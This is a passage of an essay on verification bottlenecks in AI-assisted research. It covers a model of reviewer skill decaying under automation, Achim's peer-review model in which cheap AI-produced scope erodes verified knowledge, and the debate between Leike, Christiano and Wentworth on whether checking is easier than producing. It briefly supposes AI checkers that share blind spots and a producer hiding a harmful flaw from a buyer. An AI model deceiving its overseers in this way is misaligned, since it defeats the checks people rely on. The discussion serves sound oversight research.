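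The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the simple version of the model, the wage, the budget and the growth of K are fixed in advance, and K affects only the cost of automation. The model allows for better records and monitoring, which can reveal mistakes sooner, but it doesn't predict how quickly they will improve. It also assumes that using AI to check AI makes hidden failures more likely, because the systems share blind spots. If AI checkers were accurate and independent, the gap might not widen.

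In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or by practising, and it fades at a constant rate. If automation halves the routine work and nobody practises more, people's experience eventually halves too, and verification takes twice as long. In the illustrative case, checking a paper would then take 29 hours instead of 14.5, and five reviewers could handle about seven papers a week. An organisation that automates all its junior research could therefore increase its output now but have fewer capable reviewers in ten years.

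Some indirect evidence for this is the fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, which Murray mentions in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. That figure is for the wider economy, though, and young researchers may get their training in other ways.

#### When weak papers look like strong ones

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) finds, in a model of peer review, that making research easier to produce can reduce the total amount of knowledge that reviewers verify. This can happen even if the number of researchers stays the same, so an excess of papers doesn't fully explain it.

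In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the journal editor sees only its scope, meaning how large and ambitious it is, and uses that to decide how deeply to review each paper. This works as long as producing a large, ambitious paper costs a weak researcher more than the deeper review is worth to them. Suppose the deeper review is worth $15,000 to a weak researcher and the extra scope costs $20,000. The researcher would lose $5,000 by adding it. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, the researcher would gain $13,000 instead.

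The editor can respond by demanding even more scope before granting a deep review, but this gives reviewers more to read. Or the editor can make the reviews of ambitious and modest papers more alike, but this moves reviewing time from strong work to weak work. Both reduce what an hour of reviewing achieves, and reviewers volunteer fewer hours when they expect each hour to contribute less.

Achim proves that once production is cheap enough, making it even cheaper can't increase either verified knowledge or reviewing time, and may reduce both. The decline can level off if the editor stops trying to separate strong work from weak. It continues only under further conditions, roughly that treating the two differently still saves reviewers time. Reviewers add to the loss when they withdraw. In one version of the model, if 10% more reviewing time would yield 5% more verified knowledge, their withdrawal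 increases a 3% loss to about 4%.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The editor can't observe quality directly. If the editor could, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewing time, and might increase both.
- Reviewers respond to the average contribution of an hour. If they reviewed out of duty or for pay, they might not withdraw.
- AI doesn't make reviewing easier. Achim shows that better verification technology, including automatic checks of code and proofs, raises both verified knowledge and the time that reviewers offer.

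Achim's evidence only partly fits the story. According to industry data, the share of invited reviewers who agreed fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled meanwhile, so the number of people who agreed probably stayed about the same or rose slightly. This looks more like a fixed supply of reviewers facing growing demand than reviewers withdrawing. The first step of the argument has better support. Among manuscripts written with help from language models, those with more sophisticated writing are less likely to be published, the reverse of the pattern for human-written ones, so editors who once used polished writing as a sign of quality can no longer do so.

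A formal proof of a trusted statement avoids most of this problem, because the kernel checks whether the proof is correct and a weak researcher gains nothing by making it longer. An editor has no such test for an ordinary empirical paper, and Achim's first assumption is much closer to the truth there.

### Is checking easier than producing?

In both models, checking is the bottleneck. Some alignment researchers are more hopeful because they think evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a large program written by an AI system. People are bad at finding all its bugs, but they can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real if a second AI system points it out.

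Paul Christiano uses everyday examples to defend the general claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Seeing that somebody has made a tall pile of sand is easier than making one. Borderline cases can be hard, since telling whether a pile is slightly over six inches tall might take precise instruments and a definition of "tall". But the person who asked for the pile can avoid this by asking for a taller one.

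John Wentworth objects that this intuition comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists often think about problems in a class called NP, which includes sudoku. Roughly speaking, a problem belongs to this class if a solution is easy to check, so of course checking these problems looks easy. Other problems aren't like this. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Even a very short program can defeat everyone:

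```python
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

This function counts the steps in the Collatz procedure, and nobody knows whether it stops for every positive whole number.

Christiano again replies that people can ask for something else. A person who needs a program that stops can reject this one and request another whose loop plainly ends after 100 steps. This works well when the person knows what to ask for, but less well when they can't see the problem, such as when a contractor delivers code with a security hole and the buyer doesn't know what to look for. It works even less well if the producer is trying to fool the buyer, because the buyer has to consider every possible input while the producer needs only one that causes harm.

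In Leike's example, a person can check a bug that the second AI system reports. But if the system reports nothing, confirming that the program has no bugs is as hard as before.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Christiano accepts that checking work is sometimes harder than producing it, and claims only that the difference in difficulty matters for the risks from AI. Wentworth accepts that some properties are easy to check, but thinks those properties don't include everything people need to know about a powerful AI system.

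| What a person has to check | Side it favours | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A formal proof of a statement that people already trust | Leike and Christiano | Finding the proof may take years, but a program checks it in minutes or hours |
| A reported bug or a counterexample | Leike and Christiano | One case is enough to settle it |
| A score on a hidden test set | Leike and Christiano | A program computes it |
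| That code has no security holes | Wentworth | The checker has to cover every input |
| That a baseline was at its best | Wentworth | The check can take as many training runs as the original experiment |
| That nobody has published the result before | Wentworth | No search can be complete |
| A conceptual argument about future AI | Both | A reader can confirm a flaw that somebody points out, but can't yet test the premises |

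Checking can be the bottleneck even when it is much easier than producing. Suppose a person would need 500 hours to write one of the papers in the illustrative case, which takes 14.5 hours to review. Reviewing is then about 34 times faster than writing, which fits Leike and Christiano's claim that checking is easier. But if an AI system writes the paper, a person still has to spend 14.5 hours reviewing it. That review time limits how many papers people can review, regardless of how long a person would have taken to write them.

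Christiano's habit of asking for another version is still useful because it shifts work from the reviewer to the producer, whose time is less scarce if it is a machine. A reviewer can insist on a Lean proof with standard definitions, a complete log of every run, or a claim no broader than the experiment supports. An AI system may be able to supply these overnight. But this helps only when the reviewer can describe a version that would be easy to check. Nobody yet knows what such a version would look like for an argument about what goals future AI systems will have.
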